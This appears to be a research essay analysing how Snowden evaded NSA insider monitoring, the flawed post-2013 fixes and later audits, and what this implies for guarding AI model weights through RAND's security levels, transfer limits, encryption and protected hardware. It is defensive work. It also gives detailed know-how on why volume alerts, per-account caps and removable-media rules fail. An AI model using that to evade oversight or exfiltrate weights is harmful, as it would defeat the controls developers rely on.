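Monitoring software can alert only on events that it or another program records. If the NSA logged the virtual desktop on Snowden's thin-on-thick workstation but not the physical machine beneath it, software that relied on those logs would have missed the memory cards, however quickly it worked. An agent running on the physical machine might have recorded them. It is not publicly known where the NSA placed its agents at the sites that had them.

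### The claim about Fort Meade

Officials told Sanger and Schmitt that Snowden "almost certainly would have been caught" if he had worked at Fort Meade. The headquarters had monitors to detect when someone accessed and downloaded a huge volume of data. Clapper made a similar but weaker claim on the record, telling the senators that at headquarters "the likelihood is he would have been detected a great deal sooner". The agency didn't identify Snowden until after he had left the country, so detection in April 2013, for example, would have been sooner but still after most of the copying.

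Other parts of Clapper's answer cast doubt on even the weaker claim. He said it was Snowden's job "to range across a lot of databases", which would have been just as true of an administrator in Maryland. He also called Snowden skilled at "staying below the radar", though investigators had told the Times only days earlier that the copying was hardly sophisticated and should have been easy to detect. If Hawaii had no effective monitoring, Snowden didn't need much skill to avoid it, and any skill he did have could also have helped him at Fort Meade.

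The claim was convenient for the people who made it, because it implied that the NSA could solve the problem by finishing the installation. If the monitors at headquarters would also have missed him, the agency had spent years installing something that did not work against its own administrators. The Times article itself suggests a wider problem, since it describes very high barriers against foreign intruders but "rudimentary protections against insiders" across the agency.

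NBC reported in 2013 that Snowden could reach servers at Fort Meade from his desk in Hawaii. If monitors at headquarters had measured how much data each account took from those servers, they would have counted his downloads wherever he was. The officials' claim therefore makes sense only if the monitors measured activity at the user's end, on desktop computers or on the local network at headquarters. Monitoring the servers would have covered at least part of what users in Hawaii did, with no new software on the island and no extra load on its connection.

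The House Intelligence Committee instead says that Snowden's copying set off no traffic alerts because bulk transfers were part of his job. The readable text doesn't mention the Raytheon software or the shortage of bandwidth, and its wording suggests that the NSA already had some kind of traffic alert that applied to Hawaii. If that reading is right, moving Snowden to Fort Meade would not have solved the problem, because the officials said the monitors there also looked for large volumes.

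### Why volume is a weak signal for administrators

The same amount of secret copying can be much easier to notice for one user than for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an administrator normally moves 200 gigabytes (GB) a day, an analyst normally opens 0.2 GB, and each secretly copies an extra 5 GB. The table also includes an assumed standard deviation for each person, which measures how far a typical day falls from their average.

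| Invented example | Administrator | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Usual volume per day | 200 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Volume with 5 GB of extra copying | 205 GB | 5.2 GB |
| Change | 2.5% more | 26 times as much |
| Standard deviation of ordinary days | 40 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Alert level, three standard deviations above usual | 320 GB | 0.5 GB |

The analyst copies ten times the amount that would trigger an alert, while the administrator could copy another 115 GB on the same day without triggering one. Lowering the administrator's alert level doesn't help much. If ordinary days follow a bell curve, a level of 205 GB would produce an alert on about 45 percent of the days when the administrator did nothing wrong, and security staff would soon stop paying attention to the alerts.

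Snowden's daily volumes aren't public, but a rough estimate suggests that the problem was at least this bad. The main archive he gave to Gellman and Poitras held more than 50,000 documents in 8 GB, or at most about 0.16 MB per document. At that size, the 1.5 million documents in the committee's count would come to about 240 GB. That is little more than one day's work for the administrator in the example, and less than 1 GB a day over ten months. The copying must have been uneven, since a scraping tool can download a great deal in one night, and the average size could easily be wrong. Even so, someone whose job involved moving large numbers of files could have copied everything in the committee's count without his totals looking strange.

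Volume alerts should have worked better after Snowden moved to Booz Allen as an analyst. A few gigabytes would have stood out if the software had compared him with other analysts. If it had compared him with his own past, the baseline would have been an administrator's volumes, and his activity might have appeared to fall. The officials' claim about Fort Meade is therefore more plausible for his last few weeks than for his year at Dell, when he collected most of the files.

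### Signals that would have been stronger

The kind of activity on Snowden's account would have revealed more than the amount. Software could have flagged his downloads from other agencies' web pages as outside his SharePoint work if it had a record of his tasks to check them against, such as a list of open work orders. But someone has to keep that record accurate, and an approved project, as Snowden says Heartbeat was, can be broad enough to cover almost any activity.

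The way he downloaded pages was also distinctive. By default, wget sends its name with each page request, although the user can change the name. A script that works through numbered pages requests them in order, much faster than a person can read, and keeps going when the pages are empty. The House Intelligence Committee lists automatic detection of the malicious use of scraping tools among several "relatively simple changes" that would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. Detecting the tool is simple, but deciding whether an administrator is using it maliciously is harder and again requires knowing what he is supposed to be doing.

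Snowden's searches of other employees' personal drives would have been a better signal. An administrator might open one colleague's drive to fix a problem, but has few reasons to search many, one after another. The NSA later told the committee how many drives he had searched, so its records probably contained this evidence all along. A rule could have raised an alert when one account opened files on more than a handful of other people's drives without a matching help request. Searches for misplaced secrets also cover many people's files and would have caused some false alarms, but those searches are assigned and happen at known times, so reviewers could have checked for them.

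Writing to removable media should have been the clearest signal. On a network where nearly everyone is forbidden to use portable storage, the normal amount is zero, so an alert doesn't depend on estimating how busy a person usually is. Administrators sometimes had permission to use it, but the exceptions would have been few enough for someone to check each one. However, Snowden's workstation may have been one of the few places where the NSA didn't record this activity. The committee also suggested physically disabling removable media for staff who don't need it, which would have worked even on an unmonitored machine.

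An alert on any of these signals would only have started an inquiry. Officials told NPR that someone had observed Snowden accessing secret documents, but it was assumed he was doing his job. It isn't clear whether the observer was a colleague or a security officer looking at computer records. People who questioned him directly accepted his explanations. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy expert quoted in WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data*, said agencies struggled with "the idea that the guy in the next cubicle may not be reliable".

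Fort Meade's better software would probably have led more people to question Snowden. A security officer could also have checked his answers against a record of the files he had opened and where he had copied them from, which the colleague who asked about his full drive could not do. This makes earlier detection plausible, but no public evidence supports "almost certainly". Much would have depended on what the alert showed. Snowden could have explained copying a lot of data as routine maintenance, but he would have had much more trouble explaining why he had searched the drives of the people deciding whether to hire him.

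## The NSA's controls on its administrators after 2013, and the audit of them

In June 2013, the month of Greenwald's first story, the NSA began a security programme called "Secure the Net". By 2015 it had 40 measures to tighten control of computers and data and to supervise staff more closely. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June of that year. The best public evidence of what happened is the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit that Congress requested. Redactions hide almost every number in it, but most of the reasoning is still readable.

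The NSA sorted administrators into tiers, so that each would have only the powers their assigned tasks required. It set out to reduce the number of people with privileged accounts and the number of "data transfer agents", who are allowed to move data on or off a system using removable media. Administrators would have to log in with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical token. They would also need a second person with them to enter a machine room, where the server racks would stay locked. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the programme also included two-person control of transfers to removable media.

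Some of these measures would have had much more effect on Snowden than others. The tiers could have made a large difference if they had stopped an administrator who moved files between SharePoint servers from searching other people's drives, but the redacted audit doesn't show what each tier may open. Requiring a second proof of identity doesn't stop an administrator who logs in as himself. Locked racks protect servers from someone standing next to them, but nothing in the public record places Snowden in a machine room when he copied the files, and he seems to have done it all from ordinary desktop computers.

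### Two-person control

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, mentioned a "two-man rule" in an ABC News interview on 23 June 2013, quoted in Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). Officials later described the rule in different ways. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes a news report in which Alexander said that administrators could now access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that server rooms would also need a team of two. Fox News reported that Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, said administrators had to work with a colleague when they accessed compartmented intelligence.

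A year after the leak, the NSA's technology chief, Lonny Anderson, described the controls in more detail to Welna, an NPR reporter. An administrator would use a badge to enter a room with one colleague, get the key to a rack from another, and call someone else before changing the operating software. A dishonest administrator would therefore have to deceive or recruit several people. But Anderson was mostly describing control over equipment, and he admitted that the agency was "not completely there yet".

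Two-person control can also double personnel costs, Schneier estimates in *Protecting Against Leakers*. Anderson told Welna that having staff watch one another continuously would bring the agency "to its knees". Bill Binney, a former NSA technical director, thought the approach was crazy because people fall asleep and take breaks. He preferred software that recorded every keystroke, which he had proposed in the early 1990s and colleagues had rejected as too intrusive. Anderson replied that Binney's program would not have prevented the breach. Each was defending his own project, but Anderson's objection had merit because a recording would not have distinguished Snowden's private copying from his assigned work.

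The House Intelligence Committee writes that it directed the NSA to apply two-person control to its Tier 3 administrators, apparently the most powerful ones, and to some Tier 2 administrators.

### What the auditors found in 2016

The Defense Department Office of Inspector General conducted the audit from January to July 2016. Its staff examined the seven of the 40 measures that they thought mattered most for protecting the network from insiders. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, where they inspected server rooms and interviewed privileged users. They did not visit Hawaii, so the audit offers no direct evidence about security fixes at the site Snowden had used.

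| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers | Done by December 2014 |
| Count the administrators | Done by August 2013 |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done: unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
| Two proofs of identity for administrators | Partly done: some high-risk administrators left out |
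| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully in place |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | No reduction, and a steady rise after re-enrolment began |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | No reduction, and a steady rise from March 2014 to March 2015 |

The NSA had recorded the cut in privileged users as complete in July 2013. The auditors repeatedly asked for the numbers before and after the cut, but the agency couldn't produce them. It had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet it no longer had. In June 2013 it had given the Director of National Intelligence's office a figure that it also couldn't support.

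Between July and September 2013 the NSA took privileged access away from a group of users and made them justify getting it back. An official told the auditors that the agency had chosen the group arbitrarily. It later made some users, but not all, enrol again from scratch. This produced the first usable count of privileged users, which the NSA reported as a reduction. The auditors objected that the count should have been the baseline for measuring a reduction. They used e-mails to trace the number of privileged users from March 2014 onwards and found that it kept rising.

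The count of data transfer agents had a similar history. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so in January 2014 everyone who wanted the role had to apply for it. The agency received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose steadily over the following year. Some people could be counted twice because they held two kinds of transfer authority, but that wouldn't by itself explain the increase.

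The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The NSA had not decided in advance how it would measure success, and in some cases it documented its work only after reporting a measure as complete. It first assessed the risks to its systems in April 2016, nearly three years into the programme. Gregory Smithberger, its chief information officer, answered that the agency had been "tactical" and "reactionary" because the danger was urgent. That is a fair defence of the first few months, when removing access quickly was probably more useful than studying the problem. It is less persuasive for 2015, when the NSA told Congress that it had finished 34 of the 40 measures. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that four were still outstanding in August 2016, but such totals are unreliable because, according to the audit, the NSA had counted some half-finished measures as complete.

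The public saw a redacted version of the audit in June 2017, after The New York Times sued for it. Savage (2017), in *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*, summarized it well, but wrote that making users reapply "had not significantly reduced" their number, which understates the auditors' finding of an increase. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) and Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017) both presented the weaknesses as current, but the evidence was about a year old by then.

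### The plan to cut administrators by 90 percent

On 8 August 2013, Alexander told a conference in New York that the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent, though "not fast enough". The Fiscal Times reported that the agency had about 1,000 of them. Alexander expected automation to replace them, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would happen over several years as the agency moved its data to a cloud system.

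No public document shows that the cut took place, and the nearest evidence suggests that it didn't. The auditors found that the number of privileged users rose between 2014 and 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 1,000 administrators to 100. Both could be true, because privileged users also include people such as network administrators, whose numbers may have grown. But the loss of 900 administrators would have been the NSA's best answer to the auditors' criticism, and the legible parts of its reply don't mention it. Alexander's starting figure is also doubtful, because the agency didn't know how many people had privileged access when he gave the speech.

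The technology company Unisys found it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut them to fewer than 15, its security chief told Route Fifty. Schneier also considers limiting the number of trusted people the best defence against leaks. But Alexander wanted the NSA to cut its administrators and make them work in pairs at the same time, which would have been difficult. A hundred administrators would make 50 pairs, each with 300 of the about 15,000 sites he had said needed fixing. Automation could have taken over much of the work, but an urgent repair at a distant site would still have needed two people, and managers would have been tempted to grant exceptions.

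Fewer administrators may also mean that each one has wider access. The House committee expected the intelligence agencies' new shared computing system to improve security overall, but warned that it would increase some risks. If one team runs the storage for several agencies, a dishonest member could do more damage than an administrator at a single site.

### Later audits, up to 2025

The NSA's inspector general began publishing unclassified summaries of its work in 2018. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency had still not properly set up two-person access to its data centres and equipment rooms, five years after Alexander announced it. Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism from a summary a year later. Burgess, a former CIA officer who writes about insider risk, found it again in a summary from around 2021, which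 also listed unfinished work on managing removable media.

These summaries list recommendations that the NSA has not yet carried out, so an old finding can reappear for years without a new inspection. They are better evidence that the NSA was slow to fix problems than that it failed repeatedly. They also report that the NSA did not properly scan removable media for viruses, but this finding concerns hostile software coming in and has little to do with theft.

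The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) lists a recommendation of 19 June 2015 as open in March 2024. It may come from an NSA audit of server security that the Defense Department's auditors cite with the same date, but only the date connects them. The recommendation no longer appears in the list for September 2025, which suggests that the NSA completed it after nine or ten years.

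The most recent public assessment covers October 2024 to May 2025. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), an outside accounting firm reported 13 findings and concluded that the NSA's information security programme was not effective by the government's standard, which requires a score of at least four out of five. The firm blamed inconsistent enforcement of the agency's own rules. The summary doesn't mention administrators, and the programme may have missed the standard for unrelated reasons. The inspector general also took part in a joint inspection of NSA Hawaii in 2025, but published no findings from it.

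### Whether three simple changes would have stopped Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee thought the NSA should have detected malicious scraping, disabled removable media for staff who had no work reason to use it, and required two people for any transfer to removable media. It argued that these changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took.

Detecting the scraping would have given the NSA its earliest warning, perhaps in July 2012, but if Snowden's boss had approved Heartbeat, investigators might have stopped there. Detection would also have missed anything he collected without a scraping tool, such as the files he reached with a colleague's certificate and probably the intercepts he found as an analyst.

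Disabling removable media would have worked without anyone having to judge Snowden's behaviour. The auditors date his removal of files to between August 2012 and May 2013, and he asked for his new workstation in late August, so disabled ports might have stopped him at the start. The control was weakened by its exception for people with a work reason to use removable media, which administrators were the most likely to have. Nobody has said publicly whether he was an authorised data transfer agent, and the NSA might have had trouble checking at the time because its list of agents was corrupted. At Booz Allen, he no longer had a work reason. If the NSA had disabled the ports on his old workstation when he changed jobs, he would have had much more trouble removing what he found in his last weeks, though he could still have left with everything he had already taken home.

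Two-person control of transfers would have been the strongest of the three, provided that computers enforced it. Snowden says he filled memory cards over many hours, and he seems to have done it alone. A written rule would not have stopped him, because he was already breaking one. The NSA would have had to disable the ports on ordinary desk computers, including discarded ones like those he describes in his memoir, and allow transfers only at a few supervised machines. Requiring a second login would not have been enough either, because he might have approved his own transfer with a colleague's certificate and password.

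Even a second person who knew nothing about the work would have made secret copying much harder, because Snowden would have had to ask for help and give a reason. But colleagues had accepted his explanations before, and one had knowingly helped him get around a restriction. A second person adds little protection if they trust the administrator and can see only a progress bar.

Checking every file would be impractical. At ten seconds per document, looking through the 50,000 in the main archive Snowden gave to journalists would take about 139 hours. But an approver who understood Snowden's job could have refused the request in a minute without opening any of them, because neither moving files between SharePoint servers nor supplying documents to staff over the site's network requires a memory card. The second person therefore needs to understand the task and have the authority to refuse the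 request, which usually means another administrator or the manager who assigned the work.

### Harold Martin and Jack Teixeira

Harold Martin, a longtime intelligence contractor, was arrested in August 2016, the month the auditors finished their report. Savage writes that prosecutors accused him of taking home 50 terabytes of confidential data from the NSA and other agencies. That is more than 6,000 times the size of the main archive Snowden gave to Gellman and Poitras, although size doesn't measure how sensitive the files were. According to prosecutors, Martin had been collecting for about twenty years, so he must have taken much of the material before Secure the Net began. But their indictment also lists NSA documents from 2014, which suggests that he was still taking files while the programme was under way. His case is the better evidence that the NSA itself had not fixed the problem of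 people removing files.

Jack Teixeira looked after computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, outside the NSA's control. The FBI arrested him in April 2023 for posting secret documents on Discord, a chat service. He had copied out some of the text and later photographed printed pages, so disabled USB ports and two-person control of memory cards would not have stopped him. Like Snowden, he had a technical job that gave him access to intelligence he had no need to read. Prosecutors said his superiors caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him the next month to stop looking into it, but he kept his access until his arrest.

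## How administrator access to model weights resembles and differs from the Hawaii case

Snowden, Martin and Teixeira all took documents written for people to read, whereas model weights are useful only to a computer. But people still have to store and copy the weights and repair the machines that run them, and those people have much the same powers that Snowden had as an administrator in Hawaii.

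### How developers store and run a model

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each parameter is stored in two bytes. That is 250 times the size of the main archive Snowden gave to Gellman and Poitras. Developers usually split such a model into a small number of very large files and store them on a system that many computers can reach.

A cluster of computers training a model regularly saves a full copy of the weights, so that a breakdown doesn't waste months of computing. After training, the developer copies the weights to other clusters, which run inference, meaning they answer users' questions. Each server loads the weights from storage into the memory of its processors, usually dividing them among several processors because they don't fit on one. The processors combine the weights with the user's text to calculate an answer, and only the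 answer needs to leave the server.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, the public service, and installation at another organisation. Each may need its own copy of the weights, and one poorly protected copy can undo the security of all the others. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. A copy on a laptop would pose much the same problem as the old desktops in Snowden's memoir, because monitoring in the data centre wouldn't cover it.

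### Who can reach the weights

Researchers use a model's weights when they test it, train it further or study how it works, but few need to read the weights directly. According to RAND, many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and studying a model's inner workings, give them full access anyway.

The administrators who run a cluster's storage and servers can usually open the weight files, change who else may open them, and log in to a machine while it is running the model. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's administrators may have similar control. In that case, as in Hawaii, some of the people with the broadest access work for a different organization from the one whose secrets they could take.

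Some logins belong to programs. A server that restarts has to fetch the weights without someone typing a password, so its software has its own login, called a service account. An administrator who controls the server can often use that account too, and the log would then show the program's name. Investigators in Hawaii could compare a suspicious login with its owner's movements, which isn't possible when the owner is a program. But a program does the same few things every day, so misuse of its account should be easier to notice.

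RAND's interviewees also described "break glass" access, an emergency override that can include every relevant encryption key. Its holders may work in operations or the legal department, or handle law enforcement requests. RAND was especially worried about this group because their access bypasses many other defences and some of them know little about technology. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, can also hold credentials.

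### How weights differ from the NSA's files

| | NSA files in Hawaii | Model weights | Research notes, code and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | About 1.5 million documents, by the House committee's count | A few very large files | Many small files, and what people remember |
| Value of one piece | One document can be a news story | Little by itself | One method can be valuable by itself |
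| Who needs to read it | Analysts across the agency | Almost nobody, since software loads it | Most researchers and engineers |
| Size of a serious theft | 8 GB in the main archive | Hundreds of gigabytes or more | Perhaps a few pages |

These differences mostly help the developer. If the NSA had caught Snowden after his first full memory card, he would already have had documents worth publishing. Someone who had copied a tenth of a model's weights would probably have nothing that worked. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of theft over a network, likewise treats a partial copy as far less valuable than a full one. An alert partway through the copying can therefore still prevent nearly all of the harm. However, RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in models built from many semi-independent parts.

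The need-to-know rule is also easier to apply to model weights. The NSA built its networks so that analysts could read one another's work, and it couldn't easily decide in advance which documents each would need. A developer can let millions of people use a model without letting any of them read its weights. RAND recommends that even authorised staff work through software that accepts limited requests, such as text in and text out, and never gives them the file.

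The designers of that software have to consider what many small requests add up to. RAND gives the example of code that returns the single weight at a requested position. Each request looks harmless, but someone could repeat it for every position until they had the whole model. Snowden's scripts similarly relied on NSA web pages being numbered in order. In both cases, a control would have to consider the requests together to have a chance of finding the problem, because it would miss the problem if it checked them one at a time.

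Like Snowden, administrators of model weights copy files in bulk as part of their job. Opening a new data centre means sending it every file, so a 2 TB transfer inside the developer's network may be routine. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and that the number of permitted copies be fixed. These controls should work better than they would have in Hawaii, where nobody could have kept a useful count of the copies of 1.5 million documents. If managers have approved three copies of the weights and a search finds four, at least one was not approved.

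### Research notes, code and training methods

The closest parallel to the NSA's files is the material that researchers produce while building a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's earlier work to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method could therefore save a competitor a great deal of time and money.

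These insights are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, so developers can't lock them in one place. The insights can also leak through a conversation or a visible screen. An employee who ran a scraping tool over a developer's internal wiki would be doing almost exactly what Snowden did, and the copied files might fill only a small fraction of a memory card.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard dividing information into compartments as the central defence. The serious drawback is that researchers who can't read one another's work may repeat mistakes or miss useful ideas. They expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply when protecting insights than when protecting weights.

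They also suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second. That could make sense if foreign governments mainly want the weights. But their framework introduces formal insider-threat programmes only at the third level, so the developer's insights, which most resemble what Snowden took, would have the weakest protection against insiders.

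### RAND's five security levels

RAND introduced the five levels in 2024, after interviewing experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, and defined each level by the kind of attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of controls that affect administrators |
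|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and encryption keys in a separate system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer copies, restricted software for using the weights, and approval by two people for sensitive code changes |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Outbound transfer limits built into hardware, and no phones or USB drives near the servers |
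| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works on the system alone, and lost keys are unrecoverable |

RAND's security levels don't address insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. An organisation could meet every SL2 requirement and still be vulnerable to someone like Snowden. At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 use the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

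The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. They gave a capable criminal group a 60 to 80 percent chance of bribing or persuading someone to help at a technology company with only basic security. RAND also cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. As in Hawaii, noticing such behaviour helps only if someone then checks the explanation for it.

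RAND mentions Snowden's disclosures as a source of public knowledge about the NSA's attempts to plant weaknesses in security products. Its examples of people whom an adversary paid or persuaded to cooperate include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen. Snowden would belong among the SL3 insiders because he was an employee with his own cause.

SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information. Snowden took his files from networks that carried such information, so meeting the government's standard may not protect an AI developer from its own administrators. SL5 goes further by requiring disabled ports and supervised access for everyone, which would have made his copying much harder.

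Later researchers have mostly kept RAND's security levels and tried to work out how to reach them. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies and data-centre operators, developing an SL5 standard. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach that level. He led the 2024 RAND study, so he isn't an independent judge of the framework.

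The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some of the necessary improvements, such as secure hardware supply chains and facilities, are years away. It found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count of one or two leaks of leading models by 2024, because a leak need not involve theft. There is no well-documented example of an administrator stealing weights, so any lesson from Hawaii has to come from comparing the NSA's systems with those that hold weights.

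### What an outbound transfer limit achieves

Model weights are slow to send because they are large. Two terabytes of weights (16 trillion bits) would take about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

An outbound transfer limit relies on this. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data. It suggests a total of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a 2 TB model, that would be 100 GB a year.

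RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could copy only four bits of each weight and still have a model that performs decently. For the model in this example, that copy would be 0.5 TB.

| Outbound transfer limit | Full weights (2 TB) | Reduced copy (0.5 TB) | Snowden's main archive (8 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 64 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.8 hours |
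| 100 GB per year | 20 years | 5 years | 29 days |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection to himself. RAND recommends a further safety margin because someone may find a way to make a useful copy even smaller.

The main advantage of a limit is that it works even if nobody recognises the theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes it as a hard cap that holds even if monitoring fails or someone bypasses the other defences. A slow cable would still limit an administrator who, like Snowden, had a convincing explanation.

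The limit also applies to legitimate traffic, and RAND reports a heated debate among its experts over whether this makes the limit impractical. 100 GB a year averages about 3,200 bytes per second, or roughly 500 words of plain text per second across all users. A busy commercial service needs far more. The developer could run many protected copies, each with its own limit, but every copy would add another route for taking the weights out. A limit of 10 megabits per second would allow about 200,000 words per second, but then someone could copy out the weights in less than three weeks, and the developer would again depend on noticing the theft in time.

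The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. It advises processing as much as possible inside the protected area, which it calls a weight enclave. That is easier for a text service than for one that sends out video. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) takes a complementary approach by checking the model's inference for signs of hidden copying. It aims to help systems move from SL3 towards SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

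Limits on individual accounts are weaker than a limit on the total. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, each approved researcher may take out 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 42 years to remove even the reduced copy, but all 50 accounts together could do it in ten months. Their combined 600 GB a year would be 30 percent of the full weights, although RAND suggests keeping the total below 1 percent. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but Snowden's use of a colleague's certificate shows that one person can control more than one login.

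### Copies carried out by hand

A limit on outbound network transfers would not have stopped Snowden, because he had no network route to a journalist and carried the files out of the building by hand.

The same gap exists for weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes a thief who has broken into a server and can read the weights, but it explicitly rules out plugging in a USB drive. That assumption suits a study of remote hackers, but it excludes an administrator who works in the data centre. Two terabytes of weights fit on an ordinary portable drive. Copying them at 100 megabytes per second would take about 5.6 hours, less than the eight hours that Snowden says one of his memory cards could take to fill.

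RAND therefore adds physical controls. At SL3, software blocks unapproved devices from using USB ports. At SL4, staff remove the ports or fill them with epoxy. They also may not bring phones, laptops or USB sticks near the servers. These rules have to cover every machine that can reach the weights, since one forgotten type of desktop could be as useful to a thief as the thin-on-thick workstations were to Snowden.

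For isolated networks at SL5, RAND wants several people to approve anything that leaves, and permits only media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights. In the 2 TB example, the limit is 20 GB, so a thief would have to get 100 full discs or drives past the reviewers to take a complete copy, or 25 to take the reduced copy. Snowden's main archive would have fitted on one. The rule is a good defence for weights but would do little to protect research notes.

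Data centres have an advantage over the Hawaii site because most server administrators can work remotely, and most technicians who handle the equipment don't need a login that gives access to the weights. Snowden had both a powerful account and a computer with working ports. A developer can try to ensure that no one person has both kinds of access.

Somebody may still need to carry weights as part of the job. The SL5 standard's *security architecture* page requires encrypted physical media when a transfer between enclaves is too large for the outbound limit. The same kind of exception weakened the NSA's ban on thumb drives. The transfer is much safer if the courier doesn't have the key to decrypt the drive.

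### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption at rest keeps a file scrambled in storage, so neither a thief who steals a disk nor an administrator who moves the file can use it without the key.

RAND calls for encryption even at SL1 and, from SL2 onwards, for keeping the keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases them only to approved accounts. This separation matters at least as much as the strength of the encryption, because an administrator who both runs the storage and decides which accounts may have the key can approve his own. Developers who want encryption to restrain administrators have to give the two jobs to different people.

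The weights are also vulnerable while the model runs, because an ordinary server has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. They stay in its memory in readable form for as long as the model is in use. An administrator with full control of that server may be able to read the memory or change the program that handles the weights. Encryption at rest protects only stored data, so it can't prevent this.

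At SL5, RAND rules out emergency "break glass" access by allowing no spare keys and no way to recover a lost one. A mistake could then permanently destroy a copy of the weights. If it were the only copy, the developer would have to repeat the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Managers will be tempted to keep a spare key somewhere, and if they do, the developer again has to trust whoever can reach it.

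### What protected hardware adds

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret from the people who run the server. The processor has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine can't read. In the arrangement RAND describes, the sealed area generates the encryption key and never releases it. Only code that reviewers have checked and digitally signed can run inside. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer.

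An administrator could still restart the server, replace a broken part or move the encrypted files, but couldn't read the weights. This would give AI developers a technical separation between looking after a file and being able to open it, which the NSA lacked in Hawaii.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technology, but in mid-2024 they thought it was not yet ready for full commercial use. The versions available for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, lacked protection against physical attacks. That gap matters most when defending against people who can open the machine, such as data-centre technicians.

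Whoever can approve the signed code could still approve a program that outputs the weights. Protected hardware therefore takes power away from the administrators of individual servers and concentrates it in the people who write and sign the software. RAND recommends approval by at least two people for sensitive code and, at SL4, a delay of around 24 hours so that others can object. This form of two-person control is more practical than having someone watch an administrator all day, because reviewers can read a short program carefully before it runs.

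Research is harder to do in a sealed area, because a researcher who studies a model's inner workings may need to run new code every hour and examine the weights in many ways. RAND expects training and at least some research to take place on isolated networks instead, where people can see more and security depends more on physical controls.

For SL5, RAND proposed a tamperproof device that could run a model or train it further but had no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing version. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists similar hardware as something to develop, for places such as sensitive national-security sites where trusted execution environments aren't secure enough.

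### AI agents with engineering credentials

AI developers now use agents in their own engineering work, and these agents need credentials to edit code, start training runs or diagnose faults. If an agent borrows an engineer's login, the log can't show which of them opened a file. The certificate that Snowden's colleague lent him created the same problem. Giving each agent its own account would solve this, but the account would need to lose its permissions when the task ends. Otherwise, an organisation that starts many agents a day could accumulate leftover permissions much faster than one that moves a few employees between jobs.

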